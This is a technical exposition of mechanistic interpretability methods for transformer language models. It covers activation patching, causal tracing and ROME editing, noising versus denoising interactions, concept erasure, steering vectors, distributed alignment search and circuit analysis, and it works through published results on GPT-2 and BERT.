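To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used prompts like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and measured each head's indirect effect by replacing only its attention weights from the pronoun. In GPT-2 small, ten of the 144 heads together matched the effect of all 144, and the first six selected were all in layers 4 and 5. One of the most important heads attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical person. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, which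 makes it easier for a few heads to match the total.

Changing each neuron separately gave effects that summed to 4.0, while changing all of them at once gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically, but much of the gap may come from the choice of metric. A ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of a logit difference, so effects that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. Many small effects that sum to 4.0 would give a joint effect of roughly $e^{4}-1\approx54$ without any synergy in the logits.

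### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

The best-known application concerns factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. For example, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle") with random noise three times as large as the normal variation among embeddings, instead of using a second prompt. This lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

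They then restored the clean residual stream at one layer and position at a time. Restoring it at the last token near the end of the model brought back the answer, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject also helped a lot, raising the answer's probability by 8.7 points on average.

To separate the effects of MLP layers and attention, the researchers restored the outputs of only one at a time. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs recovered 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

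A further test restored the residual stream at the subject while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer now had little effect, but restoring a later one worked almost as well as before. The answer must therefore depend on how the MLP layers in between process the early activation. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not produce this pattern.

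Meng and colleagues propose that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. In the Colosseum prompt, the MLP layers would retrieve "Rome" at "Colosseum", and attention would copy it to the last token, "of".

The averages have many exceptions. For example, when the model names the company behind Windows Media Player, the decisive lookup happens at "Windows" rather than "Player". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also reports that many facts do not show the separation between MLP layers at the subject and attention at the end. Meng and colleagues found similar average patterns in two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, though attention in the first layers seemed to matter more in those models.

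### Editing a fact somewhere else

If a middle MLP layer stores a fact, changing its weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with an editing method they call ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It builds on the view of MLP layers as memories and treats a layer's second matrix, $W$, as a map from keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the layer's average neuron activations at the subject's last token, across a number of random contexts. The value $v_*$ is an output vector that they optimise until the model gives the new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. They then change the matrix to

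$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ measures how keys vary across ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and $C$ keeps the change small for the keys of other subjects. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where facts are stored.

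Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the two results are connected. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is large. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they computed how much of the lost probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. They also edited the fact at that layer and measured how much the probability of a new, false answer rose, as a share of the maximum possible increase.

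At layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing the layers between those ranges still changed them.

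One reason for the low correlation is that editing scores varied little between layers, averaging 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But they also tested other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three other editing methods. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing added the most when they designed the edit to resemble it, by training the model to give the correct answer even though the subject was noisy.

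Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing weights can alter the output. So a successful edit isn't evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer, though many studies had treated it that way. The result doesn't refute Meng and colleagues' claim about which activations matter, because that claim rests on the patching experiments.

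A successful edit may not change the fact as a person would understand it. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* found that ROME did much worse when the test reversed the relation or used synonyms. The paper concludes that ROME changes an association between particular tokens.

### Choices that change the result

Adding noise to "Colosseum" removes all of the model's information about it, including that it is a landmark, so restoring any activation with information about the subject may help recover the original output. Using a second prompt that replaces "Colosseum" with "Louvre" keeps the information the two landmarks share, so patching finds only activations that distinguish them.

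The amount of noise also matters. When Meng and colleagues reduced it from three times the normal variation to one, the total effect was so small that they could hardly measure the contributions of individual activations. But too much noise can disrupt the model in general, a concern Kulumba and colleagues take from earlier work by Zhang and Nanda.

Using a second prompt lets the researcher choose exactly what differs between the two runs. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers to recognise whether three arbitrary tokens follow the pattern ABA or ABB. They paired examples such as "x y y" and "y x y", which follow different patterns but end in the same token, so a different token can't explain any effect of swapping activations at the third position. They found an effect there in layer 1 and traced it to three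 attention heads. They also found an effect at the end of the whole prompt, but could not interpret it the same way because the tokens at that position differed.

The choice of corrupted prompt can also hide a component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 should complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a snack to" with "Mary". If the corrupted prompt has three different names, noising ranks head 5 in layer 5 (L5H5), which helps detect the repeated name, second out of 144 heads. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, L5H5 drops out of the top 26, because the original and corrupted prompts both repeat a name and activations that only signal the repetition hardly change.

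The choice of output metric can change which components seem important, as with the neurons in GPT-2. Vig and colleagues found another example in BERT. Because BERT fills in masked words, there is no single obvious way to score a phrase of several tokens. A few heads in the large version of BERT accounted for most of the effect under one scoring rule, but the effect was spread widely under another.

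Researchers also have to choose how large a component to patch. Patching the residual stream shows at which layer information has reached a position, but not what put it there. Patching a single head or MLP layer is more specific, but may show nothing if many heads or layers each contribute a little, as the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL do. In the model that Kulumba and colleagues studied, a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Restoring the residual stream at the last position showed that the signal arrives between layers 3 and 7, but no single head in those layers recovered more than about 3% of the effect.

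Mueller and colleagues also list directions as possible mediators. When the mediator is a direction, researchers patch only the part of the activation that lies along it.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

Even with the same prompts, metric and component, noising and denoising can give very different results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the reason from the definitions of mediation analysis. As before, $a$ is the clean prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and measures the pure indirect effect:

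$$\text{PIE}=Y(a',M(a))-Y(a').$$

Noising starts from the clean run and measures what they call the natural indirect effect:

$$\text{NIE}=Y(a)-Y(a,M(a')).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

$$\text{INT}=\text{NIE}-\text{PIE}=Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))-Y(a',M(a))+Y(a').$$

So NIE = PIE + INT. Both PIE and NIE measure how much the output changes when the component's activation switches between its corrupted and clean values. The rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt for PIE and on the clean prompt for NIE. INT is therefore how much larger the component's effect is when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. The total effect is the sum of PIE, INT and the direct effect defined earlier.

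Papers use different names for the same quantity. Pearl, and later Vig and colleagues, used "natural indirect effect" for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE. The newer naming follows Robins and Greenland and the epidemiologist VanderWeele. Under the newer naming, both the gender-bias and the factual-recall experiments measured PIE.

Logic gates show how large the difference can be. Suppose the output depends on two inputs, a component and the rest of the model, and both switch from 0 in the corrupted run to 1 in the clean run. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, while an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

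| Output computed as | Both corrupted | Only component clean | Only rest clean | Both clean | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the OR gate, denoising shows that the component can produce the output by itself. Noising shows no effect, because the rest of the model can also produce it. In the AND gate, noising shows that the component is necessary, but denoising shows no effect because the component can't produce the output alone. The two methods agree only when the contributions are additive.

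In a transformer they often don't, because later layers process the residual stream in a nonlinear way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^\top\,\bar H\,\delta_B ,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream. INT is zero if either change is zero, or if the later layers act linearly over the relevant range. It tends to be small when the two prompts are similar.

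The paper tests this by ranking all attention heads by PIE and by NIE and computing the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical:

| Task | How the prompts differ | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
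| Predicting a later year | Different starting year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three different names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three different names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Predicting a later year | Different starting year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads roughly added up to the total effect, which requires INT to be small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which differed only in whether they used "she" or "he". But their own correlation of 0.603 for gender bias suggests that one should not assume INT is small even when the prompts differ little.

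The lowest correlations probably exaggerate the problem. They include every head in the model, and most heads have almost no effect on a given task, so their order may be largely arbitrary. But the most important heads also change places. These are results for five heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task with three different names, in units of logit difference:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
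|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the correct name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Copies the correct name to the output | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup for these heads | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 ranks first by PIE but only twelfth by NIE. L9H6 falls from second by PIE to 142nd out of 144 by NIE, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that it harms the model's performance. Denoising misses heads that help track the repeated name. Nine such heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is also in the top 26 by PIE. Their output is only useful if other heads then use it to suppress that name, as in an AND gate.

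Researchers can compute INT by patching each component in both directions, which takes one more run per component than either method alone. The usual benchmarks may not reveal the need for this extra run. Some use Tracr, which compiles hand-written programs into transformers and gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was practically zero for every component.

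### Backup heads and self-repair

Negative interaction helps explain why removing a component can have surprisingly little effect. Wang and colleagues identified the 26 heads that make up the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. When they removed the three name movers, the heads that copy the correct name, other heads took over much of the copying. They called these backup heads. Researchers use the term self-repair when the remaining components compensate for the loss of one.

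As in the OR gate, a backup head can contribute to the correct answer but adds little while the name movers are working. Removing it from the clean run therefore has little effect, so its NIE is low. Inserting its clean activation into the corrupted run, where nothing else supplies the correct name, has a larger effect. Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, and all four have negative INT. They rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

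This explanation is incomplete, however. INT compares two states of the whole rest of the model, so a negative value doesn't show which other components make the head redundant. If the name movers were responsible, removing them should raise the backup head's NIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for three of the four heads it changed by less than 0.02. The clearest cases of compensation were elsewhere:

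- L10H2 has an INT close to zero (−0.07), but its NIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were gone.
- L11H2 normally pushes towards the wrong name, with an NIE of −0.36. Without the name movers, it helped, with an NIE of 0.24.

Part of the difference may be because Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the logits and replaced activations with averages instead of values from a single corrupted prompt.

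To detect this kind of backup, researchers have to remove components together. For two components $A$ and $B$, the cross-interaction is

$$\text{xINT}(A,B)=\text{NIE}(A\text{ and }B\text{ together})-\text{NIE}(A)-\text{NIE}(B).$$

The cross-interaction between two components is positive if each matters more once the other is removed, as with backups, and negative if each matters less, as when one head depends on the other's output. For example, on the task of predicting a later year, replacing the output of GPT-2 small's MLP layer 1 with its average over corrupted prompts lowered the score by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the two separate drops combined, so the cross-interaction is positive, at 0.216.

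The same calculation works for groups of heads, but replacing more heads doesn't always have a larger effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit with their values from the corrupted prompts, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, so a few unusual cases can't explain the result.

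The other 118 heads account for this. When the circuit is intact, replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model. When the circuit is gone, replacing them raises it by 1.08, so they must have been making the wrong name more likely. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the rest is −2.52. Whether a head helps or harms can therefore depend on which other heads are working, and a single score per head can't show this.

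Researchers cannot feasibly check every combination of heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which they could still test, but more than $10^{43}$ possible groups. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already had a hypothesis about what the name movers did and removed all three at once.

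## Erasing, adding and swapping a single direction

Patching a whole attention head changes everything the head carries. To change only grammatical number, a researcher can find a direction for it, with a probe or by subtracting class means. The researcher can then erase the activation's component along that direction, add to it, or replace it with the component from another prompt.

### Erasing a concept

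For a unit vector $v$, erasure replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v .$$

Every activation now has a dot product of zero with $v$. If the model starts writing "the keys is", its choice of verb depended on the activations' component along $v$.

However, a new probe can often still distinguish singular from plural nouns. Suppose singular nouns average $(0,0)$ on two coordinates and plural nouns average $(2,1)$. Erasing the first coordinate leaves a difference of 1 in the second. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on what remains until no classifier does clearly better than guessing the most common label.

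In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the activations that feed BERT's output layer. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy (most common label), % | Word accuracy after erasure, % | After random erasure, % |
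|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can detect phrase boundaries in BERT fairly well, but erasing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues note that BERT may still use them in earlier layers. They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure (the rank correlation in the table is about −0.09).

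This second result is weaker than it looks, because the damage follows the number of erased directions exactly, and 738 is nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions. Subtracting the damage from random erasure raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.6. With only six properties, neither correlation is strong evidence, so the phrase-boundary result better supports the claim that a model may not need information that a probe can read.

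Erasing hundreds of directions also turns out to be unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023), named after its method, least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing exactly when all classes have the same average activation. In the example above, a single projection along $(2,1)$ achieves this. LEACE also makes the change as small as possible. For a yes/no concept, its formula reduces to

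$$r(h)=h-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means, $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each activation moves along $\delta$, by an amount that takes correlations between coordinates into account.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. With iterative erasure, removing random directions did more damage than removing the real ones for two of the three properties, but with LEACE, removing the real ones did more damage for all three. Erasing grammatical relations with LEACE lowered word accuracy to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for random directions, and erasing fine parts of speech lowered it to 71.0%, compared with 94.0%. BERT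 seems to use both properties, but grammatical relations matter far less than the original drop to 7.1% suggested.

Because LEACE changes a model's representations so little, researchers can apply it at every layer. Erasing part-of-speech information throughout LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure had no measurable effect. In Pythia 12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. Some of that damage probably comes from disrupting the model, not just from the missing information.

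Even when the class means are equal, information about the concept can remain. An MLP layer might still recover the concept from nonlinear patterns, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still tend to rank one class above the other. Suppose singular nouns always score 0, while plural nouns score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but a plural noun outranks a singular one 90% of the time.

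### Steering by addition

Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

$$h'=h+\alpha v .$$

The researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$. If $v$ is a direction for sentiment and adding it makes the model's film reviews more positive, then the later layers respond to $v$ in the intended way. That may be enough for someone who wants to control the model. But the activations may hardly vary along $v$ in ordinary text, in which case something else normally determines the sentiment of the model's output.

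Other vectors may work equally well. Adding a small multiple $\alpha v$ of a steering vector $v$ to an activation shifts the logits by about $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to that activation. If $Jv_0=0$, then $v+v_0$ has about the same effect as $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude from this that a model's outputs cannot determine a unique steering vector.

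The algebra is right, but it assumes that such a $v_0$ exists. $J$ also differs between prompts, so the same $v_0$ would need to have no effect for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of such directions from how activations vary across 200 prompts. But this variation doesn't show which changes have no effect on the later layers, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified the connection.

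They also steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, including sentiment and truthfulness. Adding a random unit vector perpendicular to $v$ barely changed how classifiers rated the outputs. But a perpendicular vector as long as $v$ changed the logits a lot. For truthfulness in Qwen, $v$ moved the logits by a distance of 113, and the perpendicular vector moved them by another 118.

Venkatesh and Kurapath still count this as support, because replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even further. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector had 0.67 to 0.73 times the effect of the replacement. One would expect about this ratio anyway, because replacing a vector with an unrelated one of the same length moves the activation $\sqrt2$ times as far as adding one, and $1/\sqrt2$ is about 0.71. The perpendicular directions therefore do affect the logits.

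Another test compared the difference of class means with the first principal component. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but led to similar sentiment ratings. The ratings would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. The experiments show that a few classifier ratings can't identify a unique vector, so successful steering with a vector doesn't justify calling it "the model's truth direction".

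### Swapping values between prompts

In a swap, the researcher sets the value along $v$ to what it was on another prompt:

$$h'_{\text{base}}=h_{\text{base}}+\big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}}-v\cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v .$$

If the base is "The keys" and the source is "The key", swapping the direction's value should change the model's verb from "are" to "is", and its output should still be about keys. The experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength, because the model produced the new value when it processed the source.

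This is activation patching restricted to one direction, and researchers also call it an interchange intervention. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to learn which directions to swap, called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the model might implement, with variables such as "the subject is plural". DAS then rotates the activations with a matrix $R$, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

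$$\hat h=R^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}+D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and 0 elsewhere. The model stays frozen. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the model's output after a swap matches what the algorithm would output if the variable took its value from the source.

One of Geiger and colleagues' examples shows why the rotation matters. A network with two hidden units checks whether both of its inputs are 1 by rotating the inputs by 20 degrees and answering "true" if the hidden units add up to more than 1.8. The hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94 for input $(0,1)$, and 0.60 and 1.28 for input $(1,1)$. Swapping the first unit from $(1,1)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $0.60+0.94=1.54$, so the answer stays "false", although it should become "true" when the first input changes to 1. Undoing the rotation before the swap makes the coordinates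 equal to the inputs, and the answer is then correct.

The theory behind this is causal abstraction. An algorithm $A$ is an abstraction of a network $N$ if

$$\tau\big(N_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=A_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some part $I$ of the network to a value $i$. Here $\tau$ translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's terms. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm. A variable of the algorithm is then realised in the subspace that $\tau$ assigns to it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe erasure, steering and patching in the same framework.

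Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in both, but researchers can only test a sample of these interventions on large models.

A perfect score doesn't establish which variable a subspace stores. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a sentence still holds after one word is replaced, for example "dog" with "mammal". DAS found a subspace for "the first word entails the second" with 100% accuracy, but they could split it into a part for each word, so it stored the two words and not the relation between them. A second network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal. Its subspaces for "this pair is equal"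 also scored 100%, but they could not be split in this way.

In DAS, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns this number. Both versions use only linear transformations, and this restriction is essential. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\tau$ can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. Overly flexible probes have the same problem.

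### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can succeed by opening a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,0,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3=x .$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0.

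With $x=1$ as the base and $x=5$ as the source, swapping the third unit gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5. Swapping along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the first two units, gives the same output. The source and base differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the swap adds $(2,2,0)$ to the base activation $(1,0,1)$. This gives $(3,2,1)$ and an output of $2\cdot2+1=5$. The swap changes the output because it takes the difference between the prompts from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and adds part of it to the second, which is normally dormant but does affect the output.

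Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find a direction for whether the correct name comes first or second, and swapped it between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. A 100% reduction in the logit difference means the model no longer prefers either name on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
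|---|---|---|
| All neurons of one MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation space is disconnected from the output. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction removes most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this MLP direction is an illusion, while further tests support the direction in the residual stream. They suggest that editing a fact can work the same way, which would explain why edits succeed in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact.

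In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, the direction of the third unit, $(0,0,1)$, also has a disconnected part, since changes to the second and third units can cancel in the output. Removing that part leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. They calculate that swapping with this remainder gives an output of only 1.8, so 80% of the effect is gone.

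But they did not rescale the remainder to unit length, which Makelov and colleagues' implementation does. With rescaling, the swap gives $(1,1.6,1.8)$ and an output of exactly 5, so the good direction passes. The suspicious direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ leaves the same remainder, so it passes too, and the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here because rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the directions. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream.

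Wu and colleagues also interpret a 4.2% rate of flipped answers as a failure to find any structure, and note that DAS accuracy was around 85% in their own work on a larger model. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often share a signal, so one may matter without flipping the answer. The average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. Reducing it by 46.7% would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1, a substantial effect. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments on facts is more convincing. Those experiments trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may have been trained just to produce the source's answer.

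Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues regard such pathways as facts about how networks work, and think methods should be able to discover them. But the first row of the table is strong evidence that GPT-2 doesn't normally send the order of the names through this MLP layer, because swapping the entire layer did not push the model towards the other name at all. Two parts of the layer might both carry the signal and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this happens in as many layers as their argument predicts.

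### Activations outside the natural range

Erasing, adding and swapping can all create activations that no text would produce. If natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, taking one coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the other from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which lies outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates can produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. It also shows that mean differences, SAE reconstructions and DAS shifted activations away from the natural distribution in practice.

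One of their examples shows how this can mislead. Call its two classes true and false statements. The network answers "true" if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and one of these units computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The true statements have activations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and the false ones $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The silent unit is 0 for all four statements. The difference of class means is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, and adding it to the first false statement gives $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$. The network now answers "true", but only because the silent unit has risen to 0.5. Steering has worked without the other two units, which normally detect true statements and are both at 0.

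Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the change, or if the claim being tested doesn't depend on how those layers process it. But a change that looks harmless on one set of prompts may alter the output on others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural distribution, and testing it in varied contexts. Using closely matched prompts also helps, because swaps between them change activations less.

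DAS can also be trained to produce activations closer to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between each swapped activation and the average of natural activations with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without lowering accuracy. In small artificial networks, directions trained with a version of the penalty also transferred better to new classes. The penalty makes swaps less likely to activate hidden pathways but can't rule this out, since even a small change may switch on a silent unit.

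## How circuits are found

Patching a head or a direction shows whether the output depends on it, but not where the head gets its information or which later components use the result. Circuit analysis studies these connections by treating the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to another if the first's output is part of the second's input. A circuit is a subgraph, leading from the input tokens to the logits, that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour.

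Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so it has an edge to every component that runs after it. With heads and MLP layers as nodes, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, partly because a component has separate edges to a later head's query, key and value.

To run a circuit by itself, researchers give the model a clean prompt but make all edges outside the circuit carry values from a corrupted run. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a node $v$ as

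$$\sum_{u\to v}\big[i_{uv}\,z_u+(1-i_{uv})\,z'_u\big],$$

where $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. If the answer hardly changes, the circuit is faithful.

Nodes can also be single neurons or learned features, which are smaller than heads and layers. Some studies treat the same component at different token positions as separate nodes. Smaller nodes are usually easier to interpret, but there are far more of them to search.

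### Induction heads

The simplest well-understood circuit in a transformer consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt is "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the tokenizer splits the surname into "Durs" and "ley". The circuit predicts "ley" as follows:

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and adds the information "the previous token is Durs" to the residual stream.
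2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in a later layer computes a query from the current token. This query has a large dot product with any key that contains "the previous token is Durs", so the head attends to the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the last position, which raises its logit.

The essential edge runs from the previous-token head's output to the induction head's key. With one attention layer, the key at "ley" would depend only on that token and its position, so the query could not match it based on the preceding token.

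Researchers find induction heads by running the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, because knowledge of names or grammar can't help predict them. An induction head should attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raise that token's logit.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a real language model. The circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a snack to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. Each corrupted prompt kept the same structure but used three different,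 unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

The circuit has 26 heads that roughly follow a simple procedure for solving the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

| Group | Heads | Attention | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is repeated, and where it first occurred |
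| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | From the last token to the second "John" | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | From the last token to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | From the last token to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Varies | Take over if the name movers are removed |

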